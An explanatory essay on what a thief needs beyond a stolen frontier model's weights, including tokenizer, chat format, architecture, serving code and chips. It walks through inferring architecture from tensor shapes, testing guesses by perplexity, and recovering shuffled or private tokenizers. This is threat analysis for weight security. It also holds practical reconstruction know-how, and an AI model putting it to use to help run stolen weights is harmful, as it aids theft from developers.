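# What a thief needs besides the weights to use a stolen frontier model

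## What a weight file contains and what must surround it

A large language model continues text by calculating how likely each possible next piece is, picking one, adding it to the end and repeating the process. The calculation uses an enormous collection of numbers, the weights, which the developer's computers adjust step by step during training until the predictions are good. After training, the weights stay fixed and the developer keeps them in a file. That file is expensive to produce for a frontier model, one about as capable as any in existence. In a report on protecting weights from theft, the American research organization RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

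Someone who steals a complete, readable copy of a weight file avoids the expense of training the model, but the file is data and does not run by itself. Running a trained model to produce output, called inference, also takes a description of the calculation, some small tables and rules, a lot of software, and specialised chips. How far these protect the developer depends on how hard each one is for an outsider to get or rebuild.

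The companies with the strongest models keep most of these details secret, so the best view of what surrounds a weight file comes from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of such a model, Kimi K3, on 27 July 2026. According to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters (a parameter is roughly one weight), of which 104 billion are active for any one piece of text. The report ranks K3 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of the other models in its tests.

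Moonshot AI has already released a successor, K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with much more post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or agent. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that it has the same total as K3, 2.8 trillion parameters, and about the same number of active ones. K3.1 Pro scores 61.2% on Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks, compared with 55.95% for K3, so two models of the same size can differ noticeably in ability because their parameters have different values.

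K3 is easier for outsiders to run than a stolen model would be. Moonshot wanted strangers to run it, so it wrote instructions and worked with the makers of serving software before the release, whereas a thief gets no such help.

### From a typed question to a reply

Suppose someone types "Is it raining in Oslo?" into an application that runs K3 and gives it access to a weather service.

The model calculates with numbers, so a tokenizer must first convert the text into them. It cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of words or single characters, and looks up each token's number in a fixed vocabulary. K3's vocabulary has about 160,000 entries. Its tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, a method that starts from single bytes and joins neighbouring pairs in a set order of priority until no pair on its list remains. The number for a word such as "Oslo" is arbitrary, but K3 was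 trained with one numbering, and a question encoded with another would be gibberish to it. The vocabulary is stored outside the weights, in a companion file called tiktoken.model, according to *Making Kimi K3 tokenization 18x faster for million-token agentic workloads* from Baseten, a company that hosts models for customers.

Before the typed words reach the tokenizer, software wraps them in a chat format, an exact arrangement of control tokens that marks who is speaking, which tools exist and where the reply begins. A text predictor that received only the question might well continue with a second question. In K3's format, one control token opens the message, a few words of ordinary text name the speaker's role, another control token separates this heading from the body, and the question follows. If a user types the characters that spell a control token, the software must encode them as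 plain text. Otherwise, as Baseten points out, the prompt changes. The same format carries the description of the weather tool and the system prompt, which is the standing instructions that an operator places before the user's text.

The weight file does not include the chat format or the code that implements it. Most developers write the format down as a short template in a standard notation, but K3's is a Python program. *Kimi K3 Is Here*, a release-day post from the vLLM team, describes how the team had to reproduce the program's behaviour in the code of vLLM, a popular inference engine (the software that loads weights onto chips and answers requests).

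The next step uses the weights. K3 has an embedding table with one row for each entry in the vocabulary. Each token's number picks out its row, a list of 7,168 numbers that represents the token from then on. This table alone contains more than a billion weights. A weight file consists of many such tables, called tensors, each with a name and a shape.

These lists then pass through 93 layers, according to K3's model card on Hugging Face, where most developers post models for download. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, lets every token draw on the tokens before it, so that the list for "Oslo" comes to reflect that somebody is asking about rain. In all but one of the layers, the second part is a mixture of experts, which contains 896 small sub-networks. A scoring step sends each token through 16 of them, plus 2 that every token uses. This is why K3 can have 2.8 trillion parameters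 and use only 104 billion at a time.

The weight file contains all the model's learned numbers, but not the architecture, which is the order in which to multiply, add and rescale them. Part of the architecture is in a configuration file, which records settings such as the number of layers. The rest is program code, stored either beside the weights or in an inference engine. Running the model also takes kernels, small programs that each do one calculation fast on a given kind of chip. The chips are accelerators, built for AI calculations, and the weights have to fit in their memory. vLLM reports that K3 "can barely fit" in one Nvidia machine with eight B300 chips, and that it needs at least sixteen of the slightly older B200 chips.

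After the last layer, one more set of weights turns the final list of numbers into a score z for every entry in the vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The temperature, T, is a setting that controls how the probability is spread across tokens. A low value concentrates it on the most likely tokens, and a high value spreads it more evenly. The software then samples, meaning it draws a token at random according to these probabilities. A second setting, top-p, can first discard the least likely tokens. At 0.95, the software keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. In its own tests of K3, Moonshot used a temperature of 1.0, with top-p at 0.95 for single-step questions and 1.0 for agent tasks. A thief could find workable values by trial and error, but without the developer's scores would find it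 hard to know when to stop looking.

The engine adds the drawn token to the end of the text and repeats the process for the next one. To avoid recalculating everything each time, it keeps a working memory for the conversation on the accelerators. In most models this is a KV cache, which grows with every token. K3 needs a KV cache in only 24 of its layers, while the other 69 keep a fixed-size summary. vLLM had to redesign part of its memory management to handle both in one model.

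K3's output has separate regions for reasoning, the answer and tool calls. In the Oslo case, the model would reason briefly and then write a request containing the name of the weather tool and the word "Oslo". Because that request is only text, software has to recognise it, contact the weather service, put the result into the chat format and run the model again. K3 can then answer that it is raining. Engineers call this software a scaffold or harness. On long tasks, it may also keep notes and repeat the cycle hundreds of times.

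### What a thief might carry off

The K3 download on Hugging Face is 1.56 terabytes in 118 files. Almost all of that is the weights, which are split across 96 files and take up about 4.5 bits per parameter, compared with the 16 that models often use. Moonshot trained K3 to tolerate this coarser storage, known as quantization. The download also includes the main configuration file (7 kilobytes), the chat-format program (23 kilobytes) and five other small files of settings and input-handling code. These seven files total about 69 kilobytes, or one part in 22 million of the download, not counting the tokenizer's vocabulary.

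Such small files are easy to steal, and also easy to miss if they sit on a different machine from the weights. Three hauls are worth telling apart:

- The bare file: the tensors with their names and shapes, and nothing else.
- The model folder: the weights with the configuration and the tokenizer, and usually the chat format. The public download of K3 is a haul of this kind.
- The folder with the serving code: all of that plus the developer's own inference software.

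A thief who has the whole model folder mostly has to follow instructions, and can also use the folder to check their work. K3's folder has no template in the standard notation, so outsiders made their own within hours of the release. A contributor to Moonshot AI's page on Hugging Face compared that template with the official program and found that the two formatted every conversation that declared tools differently. The contributor could then write a better template by testing it against the official program. A thief with only the weight file has no such reference and might never learn that the format was slightly wrong.

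Even the folder lacks some of what the developer's customers get. bibibi12345 noted in *Partial Mode Support* that Moonshot's paid service lets a customer write the start of a reply and have K3 continue it, while the published chat-format program always begins a fresh reply. A programmer could probably close that small gap, but the serving code is a bigger one. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), Moonshot opened only parts of its infrastructure alongside the weights: fast attention kernels, a library that moves data between experts on different chips, and tools for running agents in large numbers.

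### What counts as using the model

Whether the stolen files are enough depends on what the thief wants to do with them. The least demanding use is getting some correct output, which requires only that the model load and give one person sensible answers, however slowly. That may be enough for a thief who wants the answer to a single dangerous question.

Matching the developer's output quality is harder, because small mistakes in the surrounding parts can lower it without causing an obvious failure. For example, Moonshot AI trained K3 with its earlier reasoning supplied at every turn. The launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), warns that output quality "may become highly unstable" if a harness drops that reasoning. An outsider who did not know this could load every weight correctly, get a good first answer, and conclude from later ones that the model was worse than its reputation.

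Service at scale means answering many people or running many agents at once, at an acceptable speed and cost. This takes more hardware, and the choice of software begins to affect cost as well as correctness. The smallest set-up that vLLM recommends for K3 has eight chips, while Moonshot advises 64 or more. Moonshot also says that in coding work, over 90% of the text its service receives has already been processed and stored from earlier requests, and it charges a tenth of the normal input price for that text. An operator without this kind of caching would have to process the same text again with each request.

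### The 2024 claim that little else is needed

RAND's 2024 report argued that a thief who has the weights has most of what they need to use the model. Abusing it would then be "eminently feasible", with "only two prerequisites". The first was computing power for inference, at an estimated cost of less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. The second was the architecture, which RAND thought harder to keep secret than the weights because many employees need to know it and an engineer can memorize it. RAND added that the architecture "might be inferred from the structure of the weights".

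Sella Nevo, the report's first author, was a little more cautious in an interview the same year. Nevo granted that an outsider cannot always work out the exact architecture from the weights, and that deploying a model takes some understanding of machine learning. But Nevo called these problems "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights oneself.

Both statements predate the models of 2026 and the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that rising inference costs reduce what a thief gains. RAND's cost estimate is still fairly accurate as a price per token. At launch, Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, three times RAND's figure, and $3 per million new input tokens, which is below it. But Moonshot spreads the cost of its machines over many customers. A thief working alone has to rent or own at least eight of the newest chips, or sixteen of the previous kind, even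 to ask a few questions.

An extra million dollars and a few good engineers are small next to a training run that cost $100 million. But even if Nevo is right about that ratio, needing them can still stop some thieves, because a criminal group might not have the money or engineers that a government could easily provide.

RAND's list also leaves out several things the Oslo question passes through, namely the tokenizer, the chat format, the inference engine and the scaffold. This is partly because RAND was explaining why weights deserve the most protection, and it said plainly that other components matter too. RAND may also have assumed that a thief would take the small files along with the large ones or find free substitutes, which seems reasonable if the thief has the model folder. A thief with only the weight file has to work out from the tensor names and shapes a calculation that reproduces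 the original model, so RAND's "might" is a much more important qualification in that case.

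## Working out the architecture from the file alone

How much of the architecture a thief can recover from a bare weight file depends on how the developer saved the file and how closely the model follows published designs. For a conventional model, the work is mostly reading, with some trial and error. A model with unpublished calculations is much harder to reconstruct, and outsiders don't know how many the strongest closed models have.

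### What the file formats record

Many developers publish weights in the safetensors format. A safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a plain-text header. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file, and can also hold free-text notes. A program can read the header without loading the weights that follow it, so a thief could list every tensor in a huge model on an ordinary laptop.

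PyTorch, a programming library that researchers commonly use to build models, has its own file format, called a checkpoint. By default it uses Python's general method for saving objects, so opening a checkpoint carelessly can run code hidden inside it. The tensor names are informative because they usually come from variable names in the developer's program. In *llama3 from scratch*, the programmer naklecha opened the checkpoint of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 8B and printed the names. The second was "layers.0.attention.wq.weight", from which a specialist can tell that the tensor holds the query weights (wq) for attention in the first layer.

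The third common format, GGUF, reveals far more. ggml's *gguf.md*, the format's specification, requires a Llama file to include the model's width, number of layers, number of attention heads and several other settings that can't be worked out from tensor shapes. The file can also hold the tokenizer and the chat format. Older formats left most of this out, so people who downloaded *Llama 2 70B* in one of them had to enter a setting for the attention heads by hand. GGUF still gives only the name of an architecture, such as "llama", so the inference engine must already implement the calculation. The specification lists storing the calculation itself as a future extension.

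A thief at a frontier company would more likely find safetensors, a PyTorch checkpoint or some in-house format than a GGUF file, because people generally make GGUF files by converting a finished model.

### Reading Llama 3 8B from its shapes

Llama 3 8B is a good model to practise on because Meta has published the answers. Its layers have the two parts described earlier, except that the second is a single feed-forward network instead of a mixture of experts. In attention, each token's query is compared with the keys of the tokens before it, and the token then takes in a mixture of their values. These are the tensors in the file:

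| Tensor | Shape | Copies | Weights in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | 128,256 × 4,096 | 1 | 525 million |
| Query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 32 | 537 million |
| Key | 1,024 × 4,096 | 32 | 134 million |
| Value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 32 | 134 million |
| Attention output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 32 | 537 million |
| Feed-forward, gate | 14,336 × 4,096 | 32 | 1,879 million |
| Feed-forward, up | 14,336 × 4,096 | 32 | 1,879 million |
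| Feed-forward, down | 4,096 × 14,336 | 32 | 1,879 million |
| Normalization scales | 4,096 | 65 | 0.3 million |
| Output table | 128,256 × 4,096 | 1 | 525 million |

The embedding table has one row for each vocabulary entry, and its 128,256 rows match the vocabulary size in PyTorch's documentation. Each row is 4,096 numbers long, which is the model's width. The layer numbers in the names run from 0 to 31, so there are 32 layers. The last column adds up to 8,030,261,248 weights.

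Tensor shapes sometimes show dimensions that the developer's own settings give only indirectly. Meta's configuration, copied in *sku list*, gives a multiplier of 1.3 and an instruction to round up to a multiple of 1,024, and Meta's code uses those to calculate the feed-forward width of 14,336. A thief can read that width directly from the tensor's shape.

The number of attention heads is harder. A head is a slice of the query and key lists that does its own comparison, and the score it gives a pair of tokens is

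score = (q · k) / √d

where q and k are the two slices and d is their length. The query matrix produces 4,096 numbers per token and the key matrix produces 1,024. Those sizes fit 32 query heads and 8 key heads of size 128. They fit 64 and 16 heads of size 64 equally well, and 16 and 4 heads of size 256. Nothing in the shapes favours one of these, and all three will run.

Meta's settings specify 32 query heads and 8 key heads, each of size 128. A thief without the settings would probably try that size first, because it is a common choice. *Mistral weights, with shapes*, by finbarrtimbers, lists query and key matrices of exactly the same shapes as Meta's, and Mistral also chose heads of size 128. But Unsloth, a company that makes software for adapting models, pointed out that Google's first Gemma models have heads of size 256.

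Sometimes another tensor reveals the head size. In *qwen3_think_ft / state_dict_shape.json*, semran1 posted the tensor shapes of a model from the Chinese Qwen3 family. A separate normalization step acts on each query head in this model and has 128 scales, so the head size is 128. The attention output matrix takes in 4,096 numbers, so there are 32 query heads. One matrix holds the query, key and value weights and produces 5,120 numbers. Subtracting the 4,096 for queries leaves 1,024 for keys and values, or 4 heads of each.

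This is harder if the tensor names are missing. Llama 3 8B has five pairs of tensors with matching shapes: the embedding and output tables, query and attention output, key and value, gate and up, and the two normalization lists in each layer. If the file keeps the tensors in a regular order, one choice per pair covers the whole model, so there are only 2⁵ = 32 arrangements to try. If someone has also shuffled the tensors, the layers alone could go in 32! orders, about 2.6 × 10³⁵. Nobody could test those one by one, so the thief would have to find statistical clues about which tensors belong together.

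Developers also split large models across files, often to match how the model is spread across machines. Some put whole tensors in each file, which causes little trouble. Others cut each tensor into strips. Meta's list gives eight files for a Llama 2 model with a width of 8,192. Cut eight ways, an 8,192 × 8,192 query matrix appears in each file as 1,024 × 8,192, so someone who saw only one file would misjudge the model. The small normalization vectors are usually copied whole into every file, so they still show the full width. A thief with all the files has to work out which way each tensor was cut and join the strips in a consistent order.

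### What the shapes leave open

A shape fixes the size of a multiplication. Many steps in a model have no learned numbers of their own, so they leave no trace among the tensors:

- Positional encoding tells the model where each token stands. Llama 3 does this by rotating pairs of numbers in the queries and keys. Pair i in a head of size d turns by θ^(−2i/d) radians per token, and the base θ is 500,000. Llama 2 used a lower base.
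- The activation function is a simple curve that the feed-forward network applies between its multiplications. There are perhaps half a dozen common ones, and some models have unusual ones. In the workshop Han (2024), in *Low Level Technicals of LLMs*, Unsloth's co-founder Daniel Han pointed out that Nvidia's Nemotron 340B uses squared ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and squares the rest.
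- Normalization keeps the numbers in a layer at a steady scale by dividing them by √(mean(x²) + ε). The constant ε is tiny, and its value is a setting.
- In a mixture of experts, the scoring matrix shows how many experts exist, which is 128 in the Qwen3 model. It would have the same shape if each token used one expert or all of them.
- The scoring rule for experts can vary too. Suppose eight experts get scores of 2, 1 and six zeros, and the model uses the top two. Turning only those two scores into probabilities gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Turning all eight into probabilities first gives 0.46 and 0.17, so the layer's output is more than a third smaller.
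- Attention windows limit some layers to recent tokens. In Google's Gemma 3n, according to Hugging Face's *Gemma3n*, four layers with a limited view come before each layer that sees everything.
- Scaling factors can appear almost anywhere. Gemma multiplies its embeddings by the square root of the width. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, passes some numbers through 30 × tanh(x / 30), which keeps them between −30 and 30. Han admitted to having mixed up the multiplication and the division at first, with the code in plain view.
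- Storage layout matters as well. Quantized weights often come in small blocks that share a scale, and the thief has to know how the bits are packed. Even unquantized rows can be in different orders: ggml's specification includes a rearrangement of Llama's rows that leaves every shape unchanged.

### Testing guesses against known text

A thief can check a guess by running the model on ordinary text and measuring how well it predicts each next token. The usual measure is perplexity:

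perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 3.5 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.5 equally likely tokens. A badly misassembled model might score in the thousands. (The test needs the right tokenizer, which is a separate problem.)

In July 2023 users of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, ran this kind of search by accident. The program had a fixed ε of 0.000001, which was right for the first Llama models. Meta had trained Llama 2 with 0.00001. While the programmer ikawrakow was looking for one value that would suit both, another user, LostRuins, tried a range of values on Llama 2 7B with a passage of about a thousand tokens from Wikipedia. Some of the results:

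| ε | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 3.59 |
| 0.000005 | 3.499 |
| 0.00001 (Meta's value) | 3.502 |
| 0.0001 | 3.88 |
| 0.0005 | 337 |
| 0.002 | 14,316 |

The last two errors are obvious. The test is much less sensitive near the right answer, and here a wrong value scored very slightly better than Meta's own. Longer text makes such small errors easier to detect. On the first Llama, ikawrakow found that a wrong ε made little difference up to about 2,000 tokens but a larger one beyond that, raising perplexity at 8,192 tokens from 6.36 to 6.45.

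For a standard design, this makes the search manageable. Three head sizes, six activation functions, five positional bases and four values of ε give 360 combinations, and each test is one short run of the model. In practice a thief would need fewer tests, because published models suggest where to start and many settings can be tuned one at a time once the output is roughly sensible. Until then, progress is hard to detect, because if two important settings are wrong, the output may still be gibberish after the thief fixes one of them.

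A model with a wrong setting can also seem to work. xx205, in *[Bug report] Performance deterioration of LLaMA-2 model due to hardcoded rms_norm_eps*, ran Llama 2 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, using the same wrong ε. The 7B and 13B models scored only about as well as the original 7B Llama, and correcting ε brought the scores back up. In LostRuins's test on the 7B model, the same mistake had raised perplexity by just 2.5%, so a small rise in perplexity can accompany a large loss in ability. xx205 noticed the problem because Meta had published Llama 2's scores.

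Benchmark scores can also rise when a change makes the code less faithful to the original. In December 2023 the French company Mistral posted the weights of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, without explanation, and published a full write-up three days later (Willison, *Mixtral of experts*). In the meantime outsiders wrote their own code, including the preliminary version in DiscoResearch's *Mixtral 7b 8 Expert*. The developers then changed part of the calculation to match equations in earlier papers on mixtures of experts, and benchmark scores rose by a few percent. A user complained in the discussion *Really appreciate the work put into this!* that the model now failed a riddle and wrote worse code than the day before. The user was right, because the new version departed from Mistral's original implementation, and bjoernp (2023) posted a correction on 10 December in *Update modeling_moe_mistral.py*.

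If the stolen model is already on sale, a better test than any of these is to send the same prompts to the stolen copy and the developer's paid service and compare the answers, which isn't possible with an unreleased model. The service may add a hidden system prompt or hide the model's reasoning, so the answers won't match exactly, but a large gap in quality should be noticeable.

The first Gemma models show how small the remaining errors can be. Google released them in February 2024 with a technical report and working code, so outsiders had far more information than a thief with only the weights file would have. Even so, Unsloth's *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (2024), published on 6 March after about a week's work, lists eight faults in the ways people were running or describing the models. Two concerned the text around the prompt, including a typo in Google's own report, and most of the others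 came from rounding.

Chips often calculate in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 4,096 and 8,192 it can represent only every 32nd whole number. One version of Gemma stored token positions this way, so positions 8,190 and 8,191 both became 8,192, and the order of those two tokens was lost. Elsewhere in Gemma, the rounding was correct. The model multiplies its embeddings by √3,072, which is 55.4256, but Google's code rounds this to 55.5. The weights were trained with the rounded number, so new code that used the more accurate value would match the original model less closely.

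The activation function caused a similar mix-up. Gemma uses GELU, which has an exact formula and a faster approximation. The two never differ by more than about a thousandth. Some versions used the exact formula, but the approximation was right because Google had used it in training. A member of Han's audience had adapted a small Gemma model before the fixes and found it usable. After the fixes, the same weights rose on a leaderboard without retraining. Han couldn't say which fix was responsible, since several had been applied together.

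A thief who steals a conventional model will probably get it working, but may then run it for a long time at slightly below its full ability. This matters most to a state or company that wants the last few percent of a frontier model's skill, which may be why it stole the model instead of downloading a free one.

### A calculation nobody has published

Trying different values only works if the thief knows which calculation uses them. If the developer has invented a new kind of layer, the file will contain tensors with unfamiliar names and shapes, and someone will have to work out how the model uses them.

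In *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, a user of LessWrong, a forum with many readers in AI safety, asked whether thieves who stole an unreleased frontier model with no public information would end up with an "inferior bizarro model". One commenter was fairly optimistic about their chances, since the file would probably have useful names and they could find a standard activation function by trying each in turn, although pure brute force would fail on the full set of tensors. Another guessed that the work would take anywhere from "many person-months" to "millions of person-years", depending on how many new ideas the model contained, and that most of the time would go into reinventing the algorithms. For comparison, this commenter cited the effort it had taken to get Gemma working with a paper and a faulty implementation.

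The top of that range looks too high. A company with 5,000 employees puts in 50,000 person-years over a decade, and its researchers have to invent the new layers without knowing that they will work. The thief knows that they work and can test each idea on the finished weights. The bottom of the range is easier to believe, at least for a model with a few new parts. The estimate also counts human labour, and coding agents can now do much of this kind of work.

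The closest thing to a real test is Gemma 3n, a small model for phones that Google previewed on 20 May 2025. Google called the larger version a 4B model because of how much memory it takes up, but Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, noted that it has about 8 billion parameters. Much of the difference comes from an unusual feature called per-layer embeddings, which are extra tables that give each layer its own information about a token and can stay in slower storage until the model uses them.

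The preview came as a compiled file, which phones can run but people aren't meant to read. According to SourcePulse's *reverse-engineering-gemma-3n*, the file was an ordinary zip archive of components in a Google format. A programmer known as antimatter15 extracted the low-level operations with existing software, then used Claude and Gemini to interpret them and draft equivalent PyTorch code. This revealed how the per-layer embeddings worked, that the model used the same weights for its embedding and output tables, and that its layers contained LAuReL blocks, small add-ons that need about a sixteenth of the calculation of a full-sized matrix.

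Google's later description of the model, *Introducing Gemma 3n*, confirms the per-layer embeddings and LAuReL. It also names AltUp, another change to the layers, and MatFormer, a way of nesting a smaller model inside a larger one, neither of which is in SourcePulse's summary of the project. antimatter15 thought the image-processing part was probably based on MobileNetV4, but it was a new version, MobileNet-V5. SourcePulse lists both the project's creation and its last change as nine months old, so the active work probably took weeks at most. The project never produced a version that ran. Google released the full model with working code in late June, about five weeks after the preview, which left little reason to finish.

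This case was easier than working from stolen weights alone because the compiled file contained the operations in order, which a bare weight file does not, and Google's *Announcing Gemma 3n preview* had already told people about per-layer embeddings. But this was a personal project, and a government could assign a team to the job. Such a team would also read the research literature. Papers by Google researchers had described LAuReL, AltUp and MatFormer before the preview, so somebody who found strange tensors in the file would have had candidates to try. A thief would have serious trouble only if the developer had kept the idea itself secret.

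Even with published code, new parts of an architecture can be hard to work with at first. In November 2025, Perone still found information about Gemma 3n's architecture "very scarce" and made slides to explain it. Gemma 4 kept the per-layer embeddings, and ndurner reported in *Notes on Google Gemma 4* that some widely used conversions were broken because they handled these embeddings wrongly. A programmer who posted *Sharing a Swift port of Gemma 4 for mlx-swift-lm* on Apple's developer forum found that Gemma 3 code with adjusted settings couldn't load Gemma 4's weights, a failure that at least makes the problem obvious. Larger models can bring larger changes. Kimi K3 has new layer types throughout, so a thief couldn't leave them out and test the rest.

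Several people in the LessWrong discussion doubted that the problem would come up, because anyone able to steal the weights could very likely steal at least part of the code. One of them wrote that working out the architecture "isn't too hard" with that code. The person who had asked the question concluded that when experts talk about stealing weights, they mean the weights and whatever else is needed to use them.

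That is probably right for a copy taken from a machine that serves the model, since the machine needs some form of the calculation to run the weights. The code there may be compiled, as Gemma 3n's was, but it gives the thief the order of operations and something to test against. A copy taken from a backup or a storage server might come with no code. Then the thief's best shortcut may be an engineer who has worked on the model and remembers how a new layer works, which could save months of guessing.

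## Recovering the tokenizer and the chat format

To check a guessed architecture against known text, a thief has to convert that text into token numbers, and the weight file does not show which number belongs to which piece of text. The embedding table has one row per token, as does the output table if the model has a separate one, but the text for each row is in the tokenizer. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the tokenizer as a deterministic program that developers fix before training, so it is not part of the weights.

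Here is a toy vocabulary of six words. Each row has two numbers, where a real model would have thousands:

| Row | Numbers in the weight file | Text in the tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9, 0.1 | snow |
| 1 | −0.8, 0.7 | Oslo |
| 2 | 0.1, −0.9 | in |
| 3 | 0.8, 0.2 | rain |
| 4 | −0.7, 0.8 | Bergen |
| 5 | 0.2, −0.8 | is |

The thief has only the first two columns. "Rain in Oslo" should be entered as 3, 2, 1. If the thief assumed the words were in alphabetical order, they would enter 4, 1, 3, and the model would receive "Bergen Oslo rain". The model's reply would also be row numbers, which the thief would decode into the wrong words. Six words have only 720 possible orders, so the thief could try them all. But for K3's vocabulary of about 160,000 entries, the number of possible orders has more than 760,000 digits.

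Real vocabularies usually have a more helpful order. The algorithm that builds a byte-pair vocabulary adds the most frequent pairs first and numbers tokens in the order it adds them (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025, *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*). Low rows therefore tend to hold characters and common fragments, with rarer strings in higher rows. A thief who recovers the list in this order also knows which pairs the tokenizer joins first.

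The same researchers trained tokenizers on different samples of web text and found that the tokens came out in much the same overall order each time. A thief could also train one and get a rough idea of what kind of text belongs near each row. Most rows would still have the wrong text, because being off by one place gives the wrong token.

### Tokenizers a thief can download

Often none of this is necessary, because the developer has published the tokenizer. *I Know What You Said* (2025) notes that most developers don't treat tokenizers as secrets. Tong and colleagues list downloadable ones from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and DeepSeek, and give billing as a reason for making them public, since companies charge by the token and customers want to count tokens themselves. OpenAI's free *tiktoken* library runs on the customer's own computer and returns the tokenizer for a named model.

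Developers also keep using the same tokenizer for years. According to *tiktoken 3.7.0*, an unofficial library, every main OpenAI model from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to GPT-5.6 uses the same table, o200k_base. A thief who stole an unreleased model from a company that reuses tokenizers would try its current public one first. A perplexity test would show whether it was the right one, because with an unrelated tokenizer the model would predict text no better than by guessing among the whole vocabulary, and perhaps worse.

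Anthropic has not published the tokenizer for its recent Claude models, but outsiders have reconstructed much of it. After the release of Claude 3 in 2024, Rando and Tramèr, in *The Worst (But Only) Claude 3 Tokenizer*, asked the model to repeat a text and watched the reply arrive over the network one token at a time. A newer project, *ctok*, uses the token counts that Anthropic's service reports. If inserting a piece of text into a carefully built probe raises the count by one, that piece is a single token. The November 2026 version lists 48,813 pieces for the models from Claude 3 to Opus 4.6 and 15,283 for Opus 4.7. This version gave the exact count for all 272 held-out test texts.

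The tokenizer change at Opus 4.7 was also visible from outside. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, counted the tokens in one long text and got 7,335 with Opus 4.7 and 5,039 with its predecessor. Opus 4.7 appeared to be the first Claude model with a different tokenizer. According to *ctok*, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 all kept the new vocabulary.

These lists would help a thief a lot, but they aren't a complete tokenizer. They don't include the row numbers, and a token count can't always show where one token ends and the next begins. *ctok* also had to model an earlier step, in which the tokenizer apparently replaces capital letters and word boundaries with markers before splitting the text. A thief who had the full vocabulary but skipped this step would give Claude text in a form it had hardly seen in training.

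Theft aside, a developer might keep a tokenizer private because its vocabulary can reveal the data used to build it. OpenAI's vocabulary, for example, contains "davidjl", a name from a Reddit user's data, which suggests that the company built the vocabulary partly from Reddit. Tong and colleagues used such unusual tokens to test whether a tokenizer was built with a particular dataset. On a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the test scored 0.771, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

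### Matching rows to text

A thief who can't find a copy can compare the rows with one another, since training tends to give similar tokens similar rows. In the toy table, "rain" and "snow" have a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means that two rows point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. The two cities are equally close. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a version of GPT-2, "police" is near "cops" and "NYPD", "2018" is near "2019" and "2017", and "Nissan" is near "Mazda" and "Hyundai". A thief can use these similarities to group related rows, but not to work out which text each row represents, because exchanging "rain" and "snow" in the toy table would hardly change the similarities.

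A thief could recover the text of each token by comparing the stolen model with a second model whose vocabulary is known. Lee and colleagues took 20,000 tokens, calculated the similarity of every pair within one model, and compared these similarities with those for the same pairs in a related model. They matched closely in most of the GPT-2 and Llama 3 models, even between models of different widths, but not in Gemma 2. In Llama 3 models with separate embedding and output tables, only the output table matched well, so a thief would do better to start there.

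The models in each of these families share a tokenizer and probably much of their training data. A model from another company would match less closely. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes models that learned two copies of English, each with its own set of tokens. The two rows for the same piece of text had an average similarity of only 0.012. After the researchers fitted a mapping between the sets, the similarity rose to 0.560 on tokens left out of the fitting. Models from separate training runs resembled each other about as much as the two copies inside one model did. This suggests a common structure, but 0.560 is well short of a clean match, and the researchers knew some of the pairs in advance. Earlier work on translation found mappings without known pairs, and *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) reports that separately trained tables can often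 be aligned this way.

Some much higher recovery rates come from research on privacy. A customer who doesn't trust a hosting company can put the embedding table into a secret order before handing the model over:

E′[i] = E[π(i)]

Here E is the original table, π is the secret order and E′ is the table that the host receives. Huang, Hong and Wei (2026) write in *DeepInvert* that shuffling the rows offers "limited protection" by itself, because an attacker can match them to a public table. One defence they tested combines the shuffle with a geometric transformation. Against it, simple nearest-row matching recovered more than 91% of the tokens on average, and their own method recovered more than 99.8%.

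A thief probably won't do as well. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* that such attacks work because, unless the customer adds enough noise, the shuffled weights differ from the originals in little except order. The attacker can therefore sort both and match them. The thief of an unpublished model has no originals to compare against, unless the developer built the model from public weights or reused a table from an older release.

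Counting how often each number appears, the classic way to break a simple cipher, is weaker still. In *AlienLM* (2026), this method recovered fewer than 0.01% of shuffled tokens. Only a few tokens are common enough to stand out, and the rest have frequencies too similar to tell apart. Even when Lin and colleagues gave their attacker text from the same medical dataset as the victim's, the attacker's first ten guesses included the right token only 3.19% of the time.

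Unlike these attackers, the thief has a working model to question. A byte-pair vocabulary normally includes tokens for all 256 single bytes, which can spell any text. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that models trained to follow instructions can handle text split into tokens in non-standard ways. A thief who had identified only the tokens for single letters, digits and punctuation marks could therefore enter a question one character at a time, asking the model to spell an unknown token, and block every output except single characters. The answers would be unreliable for rare tokens, but the thief could test each one, because matching a token to the right text should make the model better at predicting passages that contain that text.

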